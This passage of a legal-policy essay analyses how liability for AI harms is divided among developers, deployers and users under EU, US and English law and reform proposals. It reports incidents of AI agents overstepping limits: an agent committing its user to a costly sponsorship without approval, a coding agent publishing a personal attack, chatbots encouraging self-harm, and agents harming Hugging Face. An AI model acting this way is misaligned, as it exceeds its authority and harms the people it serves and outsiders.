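Li and colleagues also argue against looking for a single "appropriate party" to bear the risk, because everyone who can reduce it needs a reason to do so. This seems right, but under their proposal, a developer and a cloud company that are both strictly liable and divide each loss in fixed shares would face the same problem as the two companies at the start. With equal shares, neither would spend $10,000 to prevent $16,000 of harm, because it would save only $8,000. The firms would need a way to make each one's final payment depend on its own conduct, perhaps through their contract or claims for contribution.

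### What happened when American states limited joint liability

These models lead to different conclusions, so evidence about actual behaviour is valuable. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s. If joint liability makes solvent defendants more careful, one might expect these restrictions to have increased accidents.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found instead that the reforms accompanied a fall in the rate of accidental deaths. They consider this consistent with the reforms leading potential defendants to take more care. In their theoretical model, neither rule is better in general, because the effect of joint liability depends on whether courts can observe how careful people were and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm.

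The domino effect is one possible explanation, since several liability can give a defendant of modest means a reason to limit its own share. Another is that victims who can no longer collect everything from one rich defendant must pursue the others, who then face a greater risk of having to pay. But deaths could also have fallen without anyone taking more care, for example if lower liability costs made medical treatment and safety equipment cheaper. States often changed multiple liability rules around the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one.

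The finding is a good reason to doubt that joint liability always makes people safer. It is weaker evidence about AI supply chains, where a few very large developers sell to many smaller firms. A developer that can pay any likely judgment is like the richer company in the domino example, so joint liability gives it the stronger reason to take care.

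## The law on developers and deployers as it stands

The European Union holds the makers of defective products jointly liable, and it is about to extend that rule to AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. That date is one day earlier than first planned because of a correction, which appears in the consolidated text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The 1985 law still governs products that reached the market before then.

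### Software as a product

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The developer in the dosing example would therefore have to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its model, however carefully it had tested the model.

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. They can't claim for financial loss alone, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The business whose data an AI deleted in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment would have to rely on some other law.

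A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some misuse. One example in the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, is somebody operating a machine without concentrating. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers in a warning. The developer of the dosing model would therefore find it hard to argue that its product was safe as long as nurses paid attention.

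The recitals also counter Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be responsible for what a learning machine does. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A passenger injured by a lift like the one in Matthias's example could claim, but the executive it left waiting would get nothing for the missed meeting, because that loss is purely financial.

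Manufacturers keep a defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available. For software that a developer can still update, the recitals apply this test to the whole period of the developer's control, not just the day of sale. A developer also usually can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

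### Component makers and firms that modify a product

Suppose the dosing company had built its product on another firm's language model. If a defect in the language model made the dosing product defective, both firms would owe the patient compensation. The language model's maker could avoid liability by proving that the problem came from the dosing product's design, for example because the dosing company's software sent it weights in pounds labelled as kilograms.

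The directive doesn't apply to someone who develops and shares a free open-source model outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if no such firm in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

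A clinic that only uses an AI system isn't on this list. The directive leaves claims against it to national law, which usually requires fault. The clinic counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, it means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment and that increases the risk or creates a new one.

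Switching off the alarm probably wouldn't qualify if the developer had given clinics a setting for that purpose. The case would be stronger if the clinic had retrained the model to recommend doses for children when the developer had designed it only for adults. Even then, the clinic could escape this liability by proving that the injury came from a part of the product it hadn't changed.

### Easier proof

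The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

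A further presumption covers cases that are too complex to prove in the usual way. If the patient would face "excessive difficulties" despite the disclosure, they only have to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works, or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides* get Tesla's crash data. They would help less with the clinic's alarm records, because the developer doesn't hold them and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The presumptions cover only whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm, so they don't help a court compare the developer's responsibility with the clinic's.

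### Who pays, and who pays them back

When several firms are liable under the directive, the patient can recover the whole loss from any of them. The fault of a third party, such as the clinic or the nurse, doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes, though the patient's own fault can. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the patient, but firms can agree on how to divide the final cost between themselves.

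A firm that has paid can seek repayment from the other liable firms, but the directive sets no percentages and no method for choosing them, so national law determines each firm's share. Germany's existing product liability statute, for instance, divides the cost among manufacturers mainly according to how far each one caused the damage. A German court would therefore again face the problem of measuring how much each firm contributed.

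The directive makes one exception for small software companies. A manufacturer that uses such a company's software as a component can agree in advance not to seek repayment from the company. This protects a start-up from a claim it couldn't survive but, like an indemnity, gives it less reason to test its software.

### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished implementing the directive. Twelve more countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government still had not put a bill before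 parliament on December 4, 2026.

A patient can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian court would therefore have to apply the old statute, reading it in line with the new directive as far as the wording allows.

Even the countries that meet the deadline will have different rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany, Sweden and several other countries keep it. The German and Slovak drafts leave out the special rule on agreements with small software companies, which Germany's government considers unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants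 to show that a case is too difficult to prove, and questions whether the directive permits this.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, has its own rule for when a deployer takes on a provider's duties. The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, keep technical documentation and have the system assessed before selling it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to supervise the system. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

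This makes sense especially in the last two cases, because the original provider may never have tested the system for its new use. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it generally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. It does not have this duty if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

The two EU laws overlap without matching exactly.

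| What the clinic does | Role under the AI Act | Position under the product liability directive |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the dosing system as instructed | Deployer | Not a manufacturer |
| Sells the system under its own name | Provider, if the system is high-risk | Manufacturer |
| Substantially modifies the system and puts it into service | Provider, if the system remains high-risk | Manufacturer, if the original maker did not control the change |
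| Uses a general chatbot to set doses | Provider, if the new purpose makes it high-risk | Unclear, because the clinic may not have modified the product |

The AI Act imposes duties on providers but doesn't divide damages among the parties. If the clinic became the provider, a regulator could fine it for failing to keep the required documentation, but the patient would receive none of the fine. Article 25 contains no rule for deciding whether the clinic should bear 30 or 50 percent of the $900,000. Breaching a provider's duty can still affect a lawsuit. For example, if a product lacks the logging that the law requires, a court applying the directive should presume that the product is defective. The breach then helps to establish that a manufacturer is liable, but the court must find another basis for dividing the cost.

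### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national fault rules, but withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a duty of care, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

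The withdrawal matters most for losses that the product liability directive excludes, such as discrimination by a hiring system, and for claims against careless deployers. The proposal would have made little difference to the patient in the dosing example. Its recitals excluded harm from human decisions that an AI had only informed, which seems to describe the nurse's approval of the dose. The clinic's silent alarm also did not affect the model's recommendation, so there was no link between the two for a court to presume.

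The proposal had no formula for dividing damages among firms either. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps its withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

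### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

The United States has no federal equivalent of these directives. State law decides most injury claims, and Colorado now has a statute that expressly divides fault between AI developers and deployers. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's broader 2024 AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

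Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. When a lawsuit alleges unlawful discrimination in such a decision under existing state law, section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide fault among developers and deployers according to their "relative fault for the violation".

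The section doesn't define relative fault or list any factors for measuring it, so it gives courts less guidance than the American Law Institute's two factors. Comparing fault could be awkward, because discrimination law can prohibit a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended that result. A court might then have to compare a developer and a deployer who both acted in good faith, which resembles the problem in *Daly* of comparing a defect with a person's carelessness.

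Under the same section, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised, configured or agreed to, and if the system materially influenced the decision. The section doesn't create joint and several liability, though it preserves any that existing law allows. It also assigns no share of the fault to the person discriminated against unless existing law already does.

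Colorado's definition of a developer resembles Article 25. A company that deliberately repurposes a general tool to make these decisions becomes a developer, and the original developer can stop being one. In Colorado this change of role directly affects who may owe damages, whereas Article 25 only moves regulatory duties.

The most unusual part is section 6-1-1707, which voids indemnity clauses that would protect a developer from the consequences of its own conduct. Suppose a landlord uses a tenant-screening system that discriminates against disabled applicants. A court awards one of them $100,000 and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the landlord and 40 percent to the developer. If the contract requires the landlord to cover all the developer's liability, the landlord would normally have to pay the developer's $40,000 too. Because section 6-1-1707 voids that clause, the developer remains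 responsible for its share.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) summarises this as a rule that firms can't shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. The law's text is a little narrower, because a developer can still rely on an indemnity if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended or offered, and the developer had supplied the documentation the law requires. Both may also buy insurance.

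The ban gives a developer with a strong bargaining position more reason to test its system, because it can't make every customer promise to pay for its mistakes.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, for decisions made from that date, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay its enforcement. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules to make that request.

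### Which firms American plaintiffs have reached

Courts have so far done more to decide which companies plaintiffs can sue over AI than to divide losses among those companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing a company that supplies hiring software. He alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability.

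In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the claim that Workday was liable as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday's tools part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anybody.

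The ruling means that a vendor may be directly liable for decisions that its customers formally made. It doesn't give an AI system any legal responsibility, because the agent in this theory is Workday, not its software.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued both Google and the company that ran the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with the app's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also kept Google in the case, partly because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component and substantially participated in integrating its technology into the app.

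The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or how much of the fault was Google's. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a technology supplier can't count on an early dismissal, at least where it was closely involved in the finished product.

In June 2026, a Munich court ruled on Google's AI summaries. Google both develops the system and publishes the summaries, so the ruling is a poor guide to dividing responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer.

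### The English example of a diagnostic tool

English law has no special statute on liability for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement concludes that existing principles are flexible enough, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Judges may well take notice of the statement, because courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

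Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the statement's example of a National Health Service trust, a public body that runs hospitals. The trust treats patients using a diagnostic tool bought from another company. If the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because it can't delegate its duty to the patient. Mills & Reeve notes that the trust may then seek a contribution from the developer. The patient needs to sue only the trust, which is left to pursue the developer and bears the risk that the developer can't pay.

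This is different from vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongdoing. An AI tool can't commit a legal wrong, so a hospital can't be vicariously liable for the tool itself, as Mishcon de Reya explains. The hospital can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. The English statement therefore rejects the analogy some American lawyers draw between an AI and an employee.

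Individual clinicians remain responsible for their own judgment. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that they record why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with its answer.

According to Whittaker's summary of the statement, careless users and developers of narrow-purpose tools are likely to be liable, while developers of general-purpose foundation models mostly are not. A foundation model's maker could be held liable more easily under the EU directive, because a component maker's liability doesn't depend on carelessness. But the injured person would still have to show that the model itself was defective.

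### The dosing example under EU and US rules

Suppose the clinic is in an EU country that has passed its new law, and the developer first sold the dosing model after the directive took effect. The first question is whether the model was defective. The developer could argue that no AI is perfect and that it sold the model for use with an alarm and a human check. That argument would be serious if the errors were rare and impossible to fix, but it is weak here because the developer knew that the model made mistakes when converting units, and people reasonably expect dosing software to get units right.

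In both versions of the example, the injury depended on the model's error, so if the model is defective, the developer owes the full $900,000. The failures of the clinic and the nurse affect only how much the developer can recover afterwards.

In the original case, a court that applied the but-for test strictly would let the developer recover nothing from the clinic or the nurse, because neither counts as a cause. In the variant, both count as causes because either safeguard would have stopped the dose. Suppose national law divides the cost by fault, with 30 percent for the developer, 50 percent for the clinic and 20 percent for the nurse, who has no money. The developer could recover $450,000 from the clinic but would have to pay the nurse's $180,000 share itself.

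In the United States, the result depends on the state. The patient could sue the developer over a defective product if the state's courts treat software as a product, as Conway did in *Garcia*. Otherwise the patient would have to prove negligence, which is easier because the developer knew of the errors. Colorado's new section wouldn't apply because a wrong dose isn't discrimination, so it wouldn't invalidate an indemnity clause between the clinic and the developer. The table assumes a state with several liability and the same percentages of fault.

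| Case and place | Developer bears | Clinic bears | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, EU | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Original, US state with several liability | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Variant, EU | $450,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
| Variant, US state with several liability | $270,000 | $450,000 | $180,000 |

The results in the EU and the American state differ only in the variant. In the original case, the but-for test leaves one liable party, so it makes no difference whether liability is joint or several. If a court counted the clinic and the nurse as causes in the original case, for policy reasons or under the NESS test, the figures for that case would match those in the variant.

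If the developer went bankrupt, the patient in the variant could collect $450,000 from the clinic in the American state. In the EU, the patient could look for another liable firm, such as an importer or the maker of a defective component, or sue the clinic under national law. In the original case, a strict but-for test would block the claim against the clinic in both places, so the patient might recover nothing if the developer were bankrupt.

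A patient could be better off under English law if the clinic owed the same duty as the hospital in the Taskforce's example, because the clinic would then be liable for its supplier's fault as well as its own. The developer's error was a but-for cause of the injury, so the clinic could owe the full $900,000 even though, under the same test, its own silent alarm caused none of the injury.

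## Proposals for dividing liability along the AI supply chain

Under existing law, the clinic in the original dosing example could owe nothing in an EU country but the whole $900,000 in England. Reformers want more consistent answers, but they disagree about what should determine each party's share. Some would base it on what each party intended, controlled or knew, and others on who was careless. Under the simplest proposals, one party would be liable for the full loss, or the loss would be spread across an industry.

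### Intention

Martin Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, thinks courts can trace anything an AI system does to choices that people made. Training adjusts a system to improve its score on an "objective function", which somebody has to choose before training starts. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the choices into five layers.

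| Layer | What somebody decides | Who decides in the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system should optimise | Developer |
| 1. Training and alignment | Which data and feedback shape its behaviour | Developer |
| 2. Deployment | Who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards | Clinic |
| 3. Use | What to ask it and how to act on the answer | Nurse |
| 4. Care after release | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Nurse, and arguably the other two |

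At each layer, a court would decide attribution by asking whether the party made the choice and what it knew or should have known. To decide causation, it would ask whether the choice led to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. For apportionment, it would decide the party's share of liability, which grows as the party's intention becomes more specific to the harmful output.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer sets the odds but doesn't choose which side comes up. On this view, the developer is answerable for releasing an unpredictable system, as it is in the main reply to Matthias's responsibility gap.

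Turning this into shares is much harder. Hilbert would make each party's share proportional to how much its intention shaped the harmful output, but the two parts of that test, specificity and influence, conflict in the dosing example. The nurse's decision was the most specific because it concerned this patient's dose. The developer's decisions covered every dose the model would ever recommend, but they had far more influence on the output. The clinic's silent alarm had no influence on the output because it mattered only after the model had made its error. Read literally, the test gives the clinic a share of zero, although Hilbert includes safeguards among the choices for which deployers are responsible.

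An expert could try to measure influence by changing one layer and running the system again. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 10 percent of test conversations. Better training data would reduce this to 1 percent, as would better instructions from the deployer, and both together would reduce it to zero. By this measure, the developer's poor data and the deployer's poor instructions each account for nine percentage points, which adds up to 18 when the total is only 10. The layers interact, as asbestos and smoking do, and Hilbert accepts that they are not independent. The tests would also measure only the effects of a decision, so the results would be the same whether the developer had been reckless or merely unlucky.

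Hilbert replies that courts have always divided fault by a rule and have never calculated it as a precise probability. Where the parties' contributions are indivisible, Hilbert would use joint and several liability. In the variant where either safeguard would have stopped the dose, the patient could therefore collect $900,000 from the developer or the clinic. This is workable, but intention then adds little to an ordinary comparison of fault, which already accounts for knowledge and recklessness. The jurors would still have to choose between 30 and 50 percent for the clinic. The layers are more useful as a checklist, because a lawyer who works through all five is unlikely to consider only the nurse's responsibility.

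### Control over the harmful step

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) starts from the single step that caused the harm and asks who planned it. The evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and approvals and the AI's outputs and actions. Yao distinguishes tool use, collaboration and drift, and divides collaboration by whether the person or the AI sets the plan.

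| Interaction | Example | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person controls every step | A calculator gives a wrong result | The maker, if the tool was defective or needed a warning |
| A person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | An agent asked to arrange a speaking slot agrees to pay for a sponsorship | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
| The AI recommends and a person acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | The developer if the interface hid the uncertainty, the lawyers if they ignored warnings |
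| The AI drifts away from any goal the person gave it | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm | The developer, even without fault |

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

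Yao would have a court use the log to check whether the user had set a goal and whether a chain of recorded steps connected that goal to the harmful step. The court would also check whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as making a binding commitment, without asking first. Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship was a way of reaching it, so the agent hadn't drifted from it. But he had never approved the purchase, so the firms that let the agent negotiate without a spending limit might be liable. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

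The types describe stages, so one incident can pass through several. Yao discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had told it to fix bugs and blog about them, which was a delegated goal, but writing the attack was closer to drift. At publication, the issue was why the system let an agent post such claims without anyone reviewing them.

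Yao borrows the rule for drift from employment law, where an employer isn't liable for an employee who abandons the job for a "frolic", such as taking the delivery van on a private trip. This explains why the user of a drifting agent shouldn't be liable, but not who should be liable instead, since an AI can't be sued as the employee can. Yao therefore has to argue separately that a system able to drift without checking back with its user has a defective design.

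The dosing model recommended a dose, and the nurse acted on it. Yao thinks professionals must question an AI's advice, but only if they have the information to do so. At the original clinic, the nurse could not have spotted the error by reading the dose, so this rule weighs against holding the nurse liable. If the software presented every dose as certain, the rule favors holding the developer liable. If the software flagged risky conversions and the clinic silenced the flags, the clinic should bear more of the liability. Yao sets no percentages, though, and often refers to "the developer or deployer" together, so the framework is clearer about how to divide liability between users and firms than among the firms themselves.

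Yao would also require agents to get confirmation before any high-risk action. The dosing clinic already had such a step, and the nurse approved every request. Yao concedes that people may get used to these requests, and that nobody has yet tested the framework on real cases or users.

Another difficulty is that the firm most likely to be sued usually keeps the log. Yao proposes counting missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design, and letting courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the records. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could gain by recording less.

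### Knowledge of the risks

A party can control a system without understanding it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) proposes that a deployer's responsibility depend on how free and well informed the deployer was when it chose to rely on the AI.

Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI agent to analyse scans. The patient may not know about the agent and can't guard against its mistakes, so making the patient bear the loss wouldn't prevent any harm. Herbosch would let the patient claim against both the developer and the doctor. The developer would be strictly liable in most cases. The doctor would be liable only for fault, but a doctor who knew more would have to take more care. For a simple tool with well-explained limits, the doctor's liability would be close to strict. The owner of a self-driving car would face a less demanding standard, because the software can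 fail in too many ways for the owner to make an equally informed choice.

This gives developers a reason to explain their systems, but it may also tempt them to send customers long lists of warnings, which cost less than repairs. Herbosch's approach partly addresses this because a court would consider the system's complexity and the deployer's expertise as well as what the developer disclosed. A developer would therefore get little credit for a warning that a clinic couldn't use.

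In the variant of the dosing example, the division would depend on whether the software company told the clinic about the conversion errors, which the example leaves open. If it did, the clinic knew the danger when it switched off the alarm, and much of the loss should move to the clinic. If it did not, the company should bear most of the loss. The distinction is sensible, but it could reward the company for disclosing an error that it should have corrected.

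Claimants also have to prove causation. Even a carefully built AI makes some errors, so a patient may struggle to show that better testing would have prevented a particular one. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" doctrine from medical malpractice, under which a court can award damages for a reduced chance of a good outcome. The doctrine might apply, for example, if better testing would have reduced conversion errors by 40 or 60 percent.

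| Chance that better testing would have prevented this error | Usual rule: more likely than not | Loss of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $0 | $360,000 |
| 60 percent | $900,000 | $540,000 |

The doctrine would help patients with weaker evidence, but if courts applied it in every case, it would cost those with stronger evidence $360,000. Either way, the percentage measures uncertainty about whether the negligence mattered, not the developer's share compared with the clinic's.

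Herbosch also proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law makes manufacturers strictly liable for such defects, so the patient wouldn't have to show what a more careful developer would have done. The patient would still need to connect the bad data to the wrong dose.

### Shared fault and easier proof

Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, also focuses on difficulties of proof in a 2025 report for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Botero Arcila observes that it is often hard to know what each firm in the chain should have done and how it contributed to the AI's output (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

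Mozilla summarises the report's analysis in three steps. Policymakers first choose a type of liability, such as fault or strict liability, then decide how the firms in the chain should share it, and finally decide how to deal with the firms' information advantage. The report's starting point is that every firm shown to be at fault should share responsibility. Claimants would get better access to evidence, and the law would ease the burden of proof or shift it to the firms. Botero Arcila would keep stricter rules for some cases.

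In product liability, jurors can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan would extend this inference to negligence. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, or behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime. Dosing software that confuses units would probably qualify.

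These reforms would make it easier for the patient to obtain the developer's test results and the history of the alarm settings. They would not solve the original dosing example, where the facts are already known and the problem is overdetermination. Even if the court presumed that the silent alarm had caused the injury, the clinic could rebut the presumption by proving that the nurse would have approved the dose anyway.

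In the variant, where all three lapses were but-for causes, the reforms could bring all three parties into the case. Jurors would then divide the loss by fault, much as they do now. If all three had taken reasonable care, the patient would normally get nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne says negligence may be the wrong framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders. To address this, Botero Arcila proposes extending product liability or strict liability to some cases, which leaves policymakers to decide which ones.

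### Component suppliers

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, applies long-standing product liability rules on suppliers of components and raw materials to those who program, fine-tune or implement AI, or who sell labelled data. American courts generally don't hold the supplier of a sound component liable just because someone built it into a dangerous product. They may hold the supplier liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. The judge in *Garcia* relied on the second ground when she kept Google in the case.

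The article lists five considerations: each firm's relative expertise, the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks, and how much each firm took part in the harmful outcome.

Suppose the software company in the dosing example had built its product on a general language model from a larger developer. The software company knows more about drug doses, and it could have added an ordinary unit converter more cheaply than the larger developer could have retrained its model. It also chose a setting where small errors injure people. For these reasons, the software company would bear most of the loss. The answer would change if the larger developer had advertised its model to hospitals or helped adapt it for calculating doses.

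A critic could reply that a language model isn't much like a steel bolt. A manufacturer can test bolts against a specification, but no customer can check everything a general model might do, and the supplier may update the model after the customer has tested it. The first and fourth considerations can account for these differences, because a supplier that knows about a weakness its customers can't find has more expertise on that point and can foresee the result.

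The list works better for deciding whether a supplier should be liable at all than for setting its percentage of the liability. The five considerations have no weights, and the last one brings back the problem of measuring how much each party contributed to a single injury. The list also gives little guidance on the clinic and the nurse, who supplied no component.

### Strict liability for developers

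If the law makes one party pay for all the harm, the victim can collect without a court having to compare the parties' responsibility. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published a model bill in July that would make developers of the most advanced "frontier" models strictly liable. Injured people could sue alone or as a group within six years of discovering the injury. Developers couldn't use contracts to make others indemnify them. Injured people could still bring claims for negligence and defective products.

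A second, milder model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the supply chain.

Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, objects that calling an activity "high-risk" isn't enough to justify strict liability. Wu prefers fault as the general rule because it lets a court consider how all the parties behaved. To help victims, Wu proposes greater transparency and disclosure of evidence.

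In the clinic variant, if the developer paid the full $900,000 and could recover nothing, the clinic would save nothing by turning its alarm back on. But strict liability towards the patient does not have to determine who bears the final cost. A ban on indemnity contracts does not by itself prevent a court from ordering contribution. The developer would pay the patient first, and the firms would then dispute their shares of the cost.

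Both bills might fail to cover the dosing company, because it may not be a frontier developer. If the company had adapted a frontier model, the second bill would lead to a dispute about whether the company had substantially altered it.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had considered several ways to make AI developers liable but had enacted none. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to strict liability. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

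In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Both drafts would suit a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own agents harmed an outsider. The patient in the dosing case is also an outsider, but the model only recommended the dose and a nurse approved it, so a court would have to decide whether the injury was the model's action.

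Other drafts rely on a duty of care. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a requirement that AI companies mitigate known major risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The override could matter as much as the new duty, because state law now decides most injury claims.

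The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would place a duty of care on deployers as well as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If the clinic and the software company had both breached that duty, a court would still need a way to divide the loss between them. The AI LEAD Act focuses on developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would let private claimants, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers under product liability law, for example over a defective design or a missing warning.

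Some senators from both parties want those who make and use advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties, like punitive damages, don't raise the problem of how to divide liability among the parties.

Other legislators would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a conditional shield from liability and require them to publish information about a model's training and specifications (VentureBeat, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

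The case for a liability shield is that developers will disclose more if disclosure doesn't expose them to lawsuits, and that customers can then take better precautions. For the patient in the original dosing example, however, shielding the software company would have much the same effect as its bankruptcy, and under a strict but-for test nobody else would owe the patient anything.

### Insurance and compensation funds

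A fund can pay the victim even when nobody can determine how to divide the loss. Hilbert sees the sharing of liability in long supply chains as a gap in existing law, and points to American schemes for hazardous waste, nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. Another federal scheme pays workers whose illnesses may have come from radiation. These schemes use causal shares in quite different ways.

| Scheme | Who pays | What a causal share does |
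|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-waste clean-up ("Superfund") | Parties connected with the site | Reduces a party's bill if it can prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm |
| Nuclear accidents | All reactor operators, through pooled insurance | Nothing, because operators contribute to the pool whoever caused the accident |
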